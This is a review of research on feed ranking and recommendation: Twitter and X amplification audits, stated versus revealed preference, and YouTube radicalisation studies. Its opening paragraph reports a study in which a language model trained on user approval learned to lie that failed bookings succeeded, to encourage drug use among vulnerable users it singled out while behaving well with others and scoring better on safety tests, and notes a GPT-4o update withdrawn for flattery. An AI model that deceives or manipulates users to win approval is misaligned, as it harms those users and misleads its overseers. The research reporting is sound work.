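Researchers have found the same incentive in chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging people who wanted to use drugs to do so. When only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop this, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The chatbot mostly exploited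 weaknesses that users already had. It came closest to changing users when they were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. It learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead. These users were also simulated, but a milder version of the problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people too much, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

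## Twitter and X audits: what the ranking adds and whether users want it

On a real platform, researchers have to record what people see and then ask them about it. An audit is a study that records what a platform shows to real or automated accounts. Twitter suits audits because since 2016 its users have been able to choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so an auditor can compare the two feeds for the same person at the same moment.

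### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed. The samples included about 46.5 million accounts with ranking and 11.6 million without, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Nearly 2 million accounts in the control group were active on a given day. All six researchers worked for Twitter or were paid to advise it.

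The researchers took a set of tweets, such as everything one party's legislators posted, and counted how many people in each group saw at least one of them. A tweet counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The amplification ratio compares the two groups:

amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of control group reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 3% of the ranked group and 2% of the control group, their amplification is 50%. Zero means ranking does not change their reach, and a negative figure means ranking reduces it.

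The tweets came from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. Every major party had positive amplification, and for some it exceeded 200%. Part of this may have little to do with politics, because the ranked feed includes tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow. In Twitter's internal tests it also kept people on the site longer, which gives them more chances to see a tweet from any politician.

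The differences between parties are more informative. In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified tweets from the largest mainstream party of the right more than those from its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. If each party's tweets had reached 10% of the control group, the Liberals would have reached about 14% of the ranked group and the Conservatives about 27%. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The other four countries were the United States, Japan, France and Spain. In Germany, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

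Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and AfD in Germany, less than moderate parties in the same country.

The results for news were weaker and depended on who had classified the outlets. Using ratings from AllSides, Huszár and colleagues found that ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets marginally more than left-wing ones. Using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, they found that ranking amplified left-wing outlets relatively little, by 10.5%, and that most other groups differed little from each other.

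The party gap disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians individually. Their amplification ranged from below zero to 400%, with no detectable link to party. The researchers point out that politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 2% of the control group and 3% of the ranked group, which is 50% amplification. If both reach the same people, the party's amplification is also 50%. But if they reach the same 2% of the control group and entirely different people in the ranked group, the party reaches 6% of the ranked group and its amplification is 200%. A party can therefore gain more than a rival because ranking spreads its tweets across more people, even if none of its politicians gains more than the rival's.

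Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most audits provide, but ranking still affected the control group indirectly, because its members saw what people with ranked feeds retweeted. Huszár and colleagues expect this to shrink the measured differences, so the true effects may be larger. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years partly because of the experiment.

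The researchers couldn't say why the right gained more, but suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. In its announcement, Twitter called the cause "a significantly more difficult question" and argued that amplification is a problem only if preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. The two are hard to separate because engineers decide which interactions the system learns from and how much each one counts.

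### Agitating posts and Elon Musk

Later data offer a possible explanation. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected feeds from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, recording each person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues used these recordings in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) to find out which accounts gained from ranking.

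Most of the participants leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They classified an account as right-leaning if most of its followers in this matched group leaned right. Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than left-leaning or neutral ones in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter less than four months earlier, gained the most from the ranking. His tweets appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none made the top ten in the ranked feeds.

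Accounts also gained more if Musk had replied to or retweeted them, and if they posted more agitating content. When the researchers controlled for these factors and for whether Twitter had verified the account, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. The right could still have gained more overall if its accounts posted more agitating tweets and the ranking rewarded such tweets, but the ranking would then have helped anyone who posted in the same way. Musk's attention can't explain the results from 2020, when he didn't own the company, but posting style could.

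The same data are evidence against the idea that ranking confines people to their own political side. Participants with the same politics had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their ranked ones. On a scale from 0 (no political sorting) to 1 (complete sorting), the chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked feeds 0.06. People had done more of the sorting themselves by choosing whom to follow.

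### AI agents as users

Real participants bring years of history, so an auditor can't easily tell whether X is responding to a person's age, for example, or to what people of that age tend to click on. Older audits used automated accounts that followed a simple script. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model.

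The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the American presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, which they built from census data and a survey of political types. For each post, they used a model to choose, in character, whether the account would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The 80 accounts that shared a persona followed the same instructions, but some differed in the age, gender or location that X could see.

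The ranked "For You" feed showed the agents more political posts than the chronological "Following" feed did, and more toxic, polarising and right-leaning ones. Both left- and right-leaning agents saw more right-leaning posts. There was no detectable increase in left-leaning posts overall, and right-leaning agents saw fewer of them.

Changing an account's visible age, gender or location made almost no difference on average. For particular personas, though, it produced about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would. These effects went in both directions, so they don't show up in the average.

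As with any chronological baseline, though, the two feeds draw on different pools of posts, because only "For You" includes posts from strangers. If posts across X were more toxic or more right-leaning than posts from the accounts an agent followed, a feed that picked strangers' posts at random would show the same tilt. Such a difference seems quite possible in the three weeks after a Republican victory.

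The difference in pools matters less for the comparisons of age, gender and location, because each of those compares similar pools. Morosini and colleagues argue that any oddities in the language model's behaviour should also cancel out in those comparisons. The oddities may not cancel out when comparing the two feeds, because X ranks posts partly by what the agent has liked, and an agent may like different things from the person it imitates.

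### What users thought of the tweets

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets they were shown, which can't be learned from agents that only record what a feed contains. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and whether the tweet showed hostility towards the other political side, which the researchers call out-group animosity.

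| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
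| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

An effect of 0.47 SD is close to moderate. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For out-group animosity, the figure would be about 57%.

In one of their preregistered hypotheses, Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms keep the versions of a ranking that bring people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious.

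Overall, users liked the ranked feed's tweets slightly better, but they were less keen on the political tweets it chose. Anger may be the reason, but the ranked feed also includes tweets from strangers, while the chronological feed shows only accounts the user follows. Users may prefer to read about politics from accounts they picked.

To check the ratings, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the tweets' emotions and slant, and its ratings showed the same pattern. A 2023 Twitter audit by Paul Bouchaud and colleagues also found more emotional content in the ranked feed. It reported that users see about 30 tweets in an average session, so ten tweets are a fair part of what they would normally read. But the researchers' own sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and people who rate twenty tweets in a row read them more closely than people scrolling casually.

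People rated the other political side in reaction to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested longer exposure by changing people's live feeds for ten days.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed for each person. They scored each of the person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

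The feed based on what users said they wanted was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the ranked one. It was also less partisan and contained less out-group animosity. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. The drawback was a political feed closer to readers' own views, and their feelings about the other side didn't detectably improve compared with the ranked feed.

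Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people more posts from their own political side than ranking by engagement did. They suggest that people may prefer their own side deliberately. This complicates the common view that bias towards one's own group is automatic and that people would correct it if they thought about it. Amanda Agan and colleagues reported evidence for that view in 2023. On Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced the effect.

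Changing how ties were broken avoided much of this drawback. When two tweets had the same score, the researchers favored the one without out-group animosity instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence because ties are common when twenty tweets can receive only three possible scores. The pool was also small, and engagement ranking had already chosen about half of it. A platform would have thousands of tweets to choose from, perhaps including polite ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

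A platform can't ask people about every post. It would have to predict their answers from a few surveys, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

### Replies to posts people dislike

Asking people about their general values takes less effort than asking them about each post. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. The researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

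Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which participants filled in a survey about their own values and researchers rated the values expressed in posts. The study used a standard psychological scheme, developed by Shalom Schwartz, that lists 19 basic values, such as humility, tolerance and hedonism. The accounts people followed mostly matched their stated values, but the posts that the ranking amplified tended to conflict with those values.

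Epstein and colleagues trace the conflict to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but these often went to posts that clashed with people's values. Under the weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If 68 of every 1,000 interactions were replies and the rest were likes, replies would contribute about two thirds of the total score. A person's occasional arguments with strangers could therefore affect their feed more than hundreds of likes. X was in effect treating outraged replies as a wish for more, the same mistake Meta's researchers had described.

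The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the conflict, but the company has partly confirmed the explanation. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into responding, but that this was no longer true. In July, X had multiplied the value of a predicted reply by 15 if the post came from a friend, which lifts friends' posts above infuriating ones from strangers. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, so outsiders can't check that figure.

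The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, according to an article by three of the researchers that Stuff republished. They attribute this to Democrats replying more often to posts they object to. They also report that the ranking was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others or protecting nature. If it did this for everyone, whatever they replied to, that alone would create a bigger mismatch for Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content. Democrats' replies and a general tilt to the right could both contribute, and the earlier evidence of such a tilt gives some reason to take that explanation seriously.

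Accounts also differ on which values the researchers compared. The article in Stuff says they took users' values from the users' own posts, whereas the paper's abstract refers to "explicitly self-stated values". This matters because what people post is closer to behaviour than to a considered statement of what they care about.

People sometimes welcome posts that don't match their values. A person who cares about tolerance may want to read people she disagrees with, and may think it worthwhile to answer them. Epstein suspects that many people want a diverse feed, and says this wish might not be among the 19 values. He and his colleagues also warn that a feed built only on shared values could become an echo chamber.

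Users may find it hard to judge even a feed designed around values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people recognised a feed re-ranked for a single value 72.6% of the time. Most people hold several values at once, but when the feed combined several, recognition fell to 61.5%.

### A model of two selves

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan built a mathematical model of users who do things they wouldn't choose on reflection. Each user has an impulsive self, which keeps scrolling if the next item is tempting, and a considered self, which cares whether the time is well spent but decides only when the impulsive self isn't tempted. The platform can observe what the user does but not which self made the decision.

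A simplified example shows how more engagement can mean less value. A woman opens an app to watch three videos, each worth one point more to her than the time it takes. After that she would rather stop, and she loses a point for every extra video she watches. Each time she tries to stop, the feed pulls her into another video with some fixed probability. If that probability is 50%, she watches one extra video on average and comes out two points ahead. If it is 80%, she watches four extra and ends up one point behind.

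| Feed | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Three good videos, 50% pull | 4 | 2 |
| Three good videos, 80% pull | 7 | −1 |
| Seven good videos, no pull | 7 | 7 |

Viewing would rise by three quarters whether a platform moved from the first feed to the second or from the first to the third. The viewing figures therefore don't distinguish the feed that wastes a user's time from the one that serves her best. A company that wanted to make its users happy could still harm them if it learned what they want only from what they watch.

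In the model, the considered self can also decide not to open the app. If the woman knows that the second feed will leave her worse off, she stays away. Making a feed harder to put down can therefore raise viewing for a while and then drive people away. How quickly this happens depends on how well people foresee their own behaviour, and many evidently don't do so well.

This suggests looking at decisions that people make away from the feed. Milli and colleagues describe one such approach, by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, which treats returning to a platform as a sign of what people value on reflection. But people can also return out of habit, and Kuaishou's recommender, which learned to shorten the time before users next opened the app, would get the same reward either way.

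Separating impulsive actions from thoughtful ones is no easier. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* draws on the same psychology and classifies likes and reposts as impulsive and replies as thoughtful, because a reply takes effort to write. In its data from the 2024 election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement when the post linked to an unreliable source and 46% when it linked to a reliable one. The paper proposes that X hold back posts until the model predicts enough replies and quotations, and in a simulation this shifted exposure away from unreliable sources.

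Epstein's results suggest the opposite, because the replies in his data were often angry reactions to posts that people disliked. Both findings could be right. A rule that required replies might reduce misinformation but increase quarrels, since accurate posts can also infuriate people. The content of a reply is probably better evidence of which self was acting than the fact that someone replied.

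### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of revealed preference argue that survey answers are often aspirational, because people may describe what the person they would like to be would watch or read. In 2009 Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman reported that customers of an Australian DVD rental company kept worthy films such as documentaries longer than more entertaining ones, presumably because they kept putting off watching them. A service that sent customers only what they said they ought to watch would therefore have sent many films that sat unwatched. People also give up nothing by stating a preference in a survey, whereas someone who spends half an hour on a feed gives up whatever else she could have done.

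In Twitter's tests, users spent more time on the site when they had the ranked feed, which they could leave at any time. Nature Asia (2026) reports that users assigned to the ranked feed in the 2023 experiment on X also engaged more. If people disliked ranking as much as they sometimes say, more of them would probably switch it off or use the platform less.

This is a reasonable argument against relying on surveys alone, but it is weaker than it seems. Most platforms show the ranked feed by default, and people tend to keep defaults they don't like. The second feed in the table would also lead people to spend extra time on the site. And Milli and colleagues asked people about actual tweets rather than an ideal feed, which leaves less room for aspirational answers, though participants might still be embarrassed to admit that they enjoy insults.

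In polls about feeds in general, more people favour chronological order than algorithmic order. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans in a 2026 poll preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. When an earlier YouGov poll asked about each option separately, 76% called chronological order a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so many people must have approved of both.

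The heaviest users in the 2026 poll leaned the other way, with 44% preferring algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. They know ranked feeds best, which helps the case for revealed preference. But people can prefer a ranked feed to a chronological one and still want to spend less time on either. In YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies*, 67% of people who spent at least three hours a day on social media wanted to cut back, compared with 46% of all users.

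Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on YouGov's American findings, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. If so, the feed would be changing what people want. The poll is consistent with this, but it would show the same pattern if people who already liked ranked feeds used social media more. Age could also explain the pattern, since the report notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, and in Britain at least, young people use social media much more than old people. Randomly assigning new users to a ranked or chronological feed, and later letting them choose, would test whether people learn to like ranking.

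## YouTube: whether recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos

The best-known claim that a recommender system changes people's politics is about YouTube. In a 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described recommendations that grew more extreme whatever she watched. Videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. YouTube was trying to maximise watch time, and Tufekci thought its system recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. She wrote that the site might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

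For YouTube to lead viewers to extreme videos, its recommendations must become more extreme, viewers must accept them, and their opinions must change as a result. Researchers call this path a "rabbit hole". A "filter bubble" is milder because its recommendations keep matching the viewer's side without becoming more extreme.

### What comment histories show

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for a path to extreme videos in 72 million public comments. They sorted 281 channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" channels featured academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. The "alt-lite" were right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas. The "alt-right" channels were openly white nationalist. Another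 68 channels, from ordinary media outlets, served as a comparison.

The researchers checked whether people who had commented only on the two milder groups later commented on alt-right videos. Of those who had done so by 2017 and commented again in 2018, about 12% commented on alt-right videos, more than 60,000 people. Among people who had commented only on media channels, the figure was around 5%. About 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the milder channels. The comments seem to be a fair sign of agreement, since only 5 of the 900 that the researchers read criticised the video.

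This is good evidence that people moved from milder channels to alt-right ones, but their comments don't show why. They may have clicked on a recommendation, followed a link from another site or searched for a name they had heard. Some may have watched alt-right videos for years before commenting on one. The order in which people commented could also depend partly on which videos were available. Alt-right channels published little before 2016, so someone who liked all three groups of channels would often have commented on the milder ones first. That explains less of the movement after 2017, when there were plenty of alt-right videos to comment on.

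Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who clicked on them at random. About one in 25 simulated viewers who started from an alt-lite channel and followed recommended channels came across an alt-right channel within five steps. Among those who followed recommended videos instead, about one in 2,000 did. The researchers weren't logged in, so YouTube had no viewing history to work from, and they declined to make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

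### YouTube's changes in 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change affected less than 1% of videos, which stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. To identify these videos, outside evaluators rate a sample, with up to nine opinions on each, and software learns from their ratings to find similar ones.

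YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported in June that US watch time of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the fall at 70%, counting only recommended videos from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can't check either figure. If they are right, they somewhat support Tufekci's view, because such a large fall means the old system must have been sending a fair number of viewers to these videos. But much of this material was not political, and the figures don't show whether anyone reached it step by step.

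Almost all the later evidence comes from the changed system.

### Accounts that accept every recommendation

Researchers can use automated accounts, often called sock puppets, to test what YouTube recommends. These accounts play chosen videos to build a watch history, then record the recommendations they get.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran the largest such audit, with 100,000 bots. Each watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five political categories between "very left" and "very right". The researchers estimated a video's slant from the Twitter users who had shared it:

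slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of prominent right-wing and left-wing accounts those users followed. The slant runs from −1 to +1. If they followed 30 accounts on the right and 10 on the left, it is 0.5.

After training, the bots' homepages mostly matched their politics. The top recommendation was a very-left video for 58% of the very-left bots and a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Each bot then followed a trail of "up next" recommendations. Over 20 steps, the average slant of the very-right videos that the very-right bots watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent figure for the very-left bots went from −0.75 to −0.79. Compared with the start of the trail, the share of very-right videos offered to the very-right bots was 70% higher after one video and 37% higher at the end, so it did not climb steadily.

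The researchers also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier studies had listed as problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. About 36% of the bots encountered at least one, but a low rate is enough to produce a figure that high. If such channels supplied a constant 2% of recommendations, a third of all 20-video trails would include one. The list is also broad, covering socialist, religious conservative and Intellectual Dark Web channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones.

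Bot audits don't agree well. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, since even bots trained on centrist videos got more right-leaning recommendations than left-leaning ones. An audit with 360 bots, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, found a tilt to the left. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), an earlier audit by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev found that YouTube favoured mainstream media over radical channels. But a 2022 literature review by Muhsin Yesilada and Stephan Lewandowsky, *Systematic review*, concluded that the recommender can help lead people to problematic content.

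Most of this work is about the United States. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) covers the French presidential campaign of 2022 and found that recommendations drifted in the direction its title describes. Its bots started with no viewing history, opened a random video in YouTube's national news section and let autoplay choose the next four. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used bots inside Kyrgyzstan, but it studied what it calls colonial content, not extremism.

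All these bots play whatever video comes next. Some people watch like that, because autoplay starts the next video unless they stop it. But most viewers skip what doesn't interest them, and YouTube uses those skips to adjust its recommendations. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and that they have no data on whether users do.

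### The amplification paradox

Records of real viewing suggest that recommendations aren't the main way viewers reach extreme videos, even though audits find that recommendations favour these videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how both findings could be true.

The simulation has 600 users, whose politics range from left to right, and 600 items in five political categories. Far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. For each user, the system finds the ten users with the most similar histories and recommends items they consumed, 20 at a time.

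When simulated users pick recommended items at random, as a bot might, they see more and more extreme items wherever they start. For a user whose history begins with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users are instead more likely to pick items they value, those who start in the centre rarely see or choose far-right items. An audit that uses random-clicking bots can therefore make a recommender look radicalising even if it looks harmless when people use it.

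The researchers measure amplification against what each user would choose from the whole catalogue without a recommender. By this measure, the system did not amplify the most extreme categories for any group of users. The result depends on how few people like an item, not on its politics, so it could apply equally to other niche videos, such as those about Japanese carpentry.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters and compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two findings can both be true, but not that YouTube works this way. The model also fixes each user's tastes in advance, so nobody in it can be radicalised. It offers a possible explanation for why researchers disagree about exposure, but it can't be used to test whether recommendations change people.

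### Bots that copy real viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) gave bots the viewing histories of real people. The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected from October 2021 to December 2022. The person's news viewing was mainly far-right in 93 of these histories and centrist in the other 32. Far-right histories made up only 1.1% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

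For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. They then chose their next 60 videos in different ways:

- The control bot watched what the person had actually watched next.
- Another always took the top "up next" video.
- Another picked at random from the sidebar beside the video.
- Another picked at random from the homepage.

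The researchers scored each video by the partisanship of its channel and estimated the person's own part like this:

user's preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

If the person's videos averaged 0.20 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.12, the difference would be 0.08, so the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. A negative difference would mean that the recommendations were pushing towards partisanship.

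The estimates were positive for all three ways of following recommendations, at roughly 0.6 SD for the homepage, 0.4 SD for "up next" and 0.2 SD for the random sidebar choice. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a viewer's history. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a centrist viewer had watched. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage for at least 90. The homepage adjusted more slowly for bots that had previously watched 120 far-right videos than for those that had watched 30.

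These results contradict the idea that YouTube in 2023 led far-right viewers to more extreme videos than they would have watched anyway. They are weaker evidence about where those viewers' tastes came from, because the researchers measured preference by what people went on to watch after years of using YouTube, with recommendations on the screen. If YouTube had given someone a taste for far-right videos in 2017, the researchers would have counted it as the person's own preference. A recommender that mixes in popular videos will also seem moderate compared with anyone who has unusual tastes.

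The study also has practical limits because the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, had no data from phones, and gave every video on a channel the same score.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) adds a small piece of evidence from a panel of heavy news consumers, most of them partisan. YouTube's own ordering scored 0.48 on a measure where 0.5 means that an ordering doesn't favour problematic videos.

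### How people reached extreme channels in 2020

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tracked 1,181 Americans from July to December 2020 with a browser extension that logged what they watched on YouTube and saved the recommendations beside each video. The researchers used expert lists to label channels as "extremist", such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, or "alternative", if they presented discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The "alternative" label is loose enough to include Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on alternative videos.

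Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video, and 6% watched any extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type made 93% of the views of alternative videos and 85% of the views of extremist ones. About half of visits to these videos came from outside YouTube, for example from other social media, which is only slightly more than the roughly 42% for mainstream news videos.

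To count rabbit holes, the researchers applied four conditions, one on top of another:

| Condition | Participants | Video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The person didn't subscribe to the new channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The person subscribed to no channels of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

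For extremist channels alone, the figures in the last row would be 1.0% of participants and 0.002% of visits. Although such visits were very rare, 1% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 2.5 million people reaching an extremist channel this way in less than half a year.

When someone was watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. YouTube helped people who already watched these videos find more of them, even if it rarely led new viewers to them.

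People who had expressed the most hostility towards women in a 2018 survey spent far more time on both kinds of channel. This suggests that the attitude came before the viewing, but YouTube may have contributed to it before the survey. Chen and colleagues likewise note that some subscriptions may have begun with a recommendation before 2019.

What people read on other sites may also affect what YouTube recommends to them. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which bots read political or misleading news articles elsewhere and then check whether their YouTube homepages have changed.

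### Changing what people are recommended

None of these studies measured whether recommendations change opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations.

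In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. About a week later, they watched a video on the topic and then chose up to four more, picking each from four recommendations. In the "slanted" version, three recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and one took the other side. In the "balanced" version, there were two of each. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants answered the questions again right after the session, which lasted 23 minutes on average.

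With the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But people clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted version offered more videos from one side. As in the earlier cooking example, people chose differently mainly because they were offered different options.

The recommendations hardly changed what viewers thought. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects on policy attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. For comparison, a shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The recommendations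 had no consistent effect on trust in the media or on affective polarization, the gap in warmth towards the two parties.

The experiments could detect persuasion. With slanted recommendations, moderates whose first video was conservative ended up slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea directly by assigning 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that stayed at the same level.

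Twenty-three minutes is short compared with years of viewing, but Liu and colleagues point out that persuasion experiments often find effects after much less, with a median exposure of 101 seconds in the ones they reviewed. The choice of topics is a more serious limitation, because for ethical reasons they avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are central to the radicalisation claim. Most people also already have some opinion on guns and wages, and may be easier to persuade on a subject they have never considered.

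### Small groups and slow change

Averages can hide a large effect on a few people. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in 100 by 0.5, half the length of the attitude scale, and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.005. The first three experiments could not reliably detect shifts smaller than 0.02 to 0.04, so they would miss this effect. Liu and colleagues looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but the people most at risk may not differ from others in any of these ways. They are also hard to recruit. In the 2020 browsing data, the 0.6% who did most of the extremist viewing would be about seven participants.

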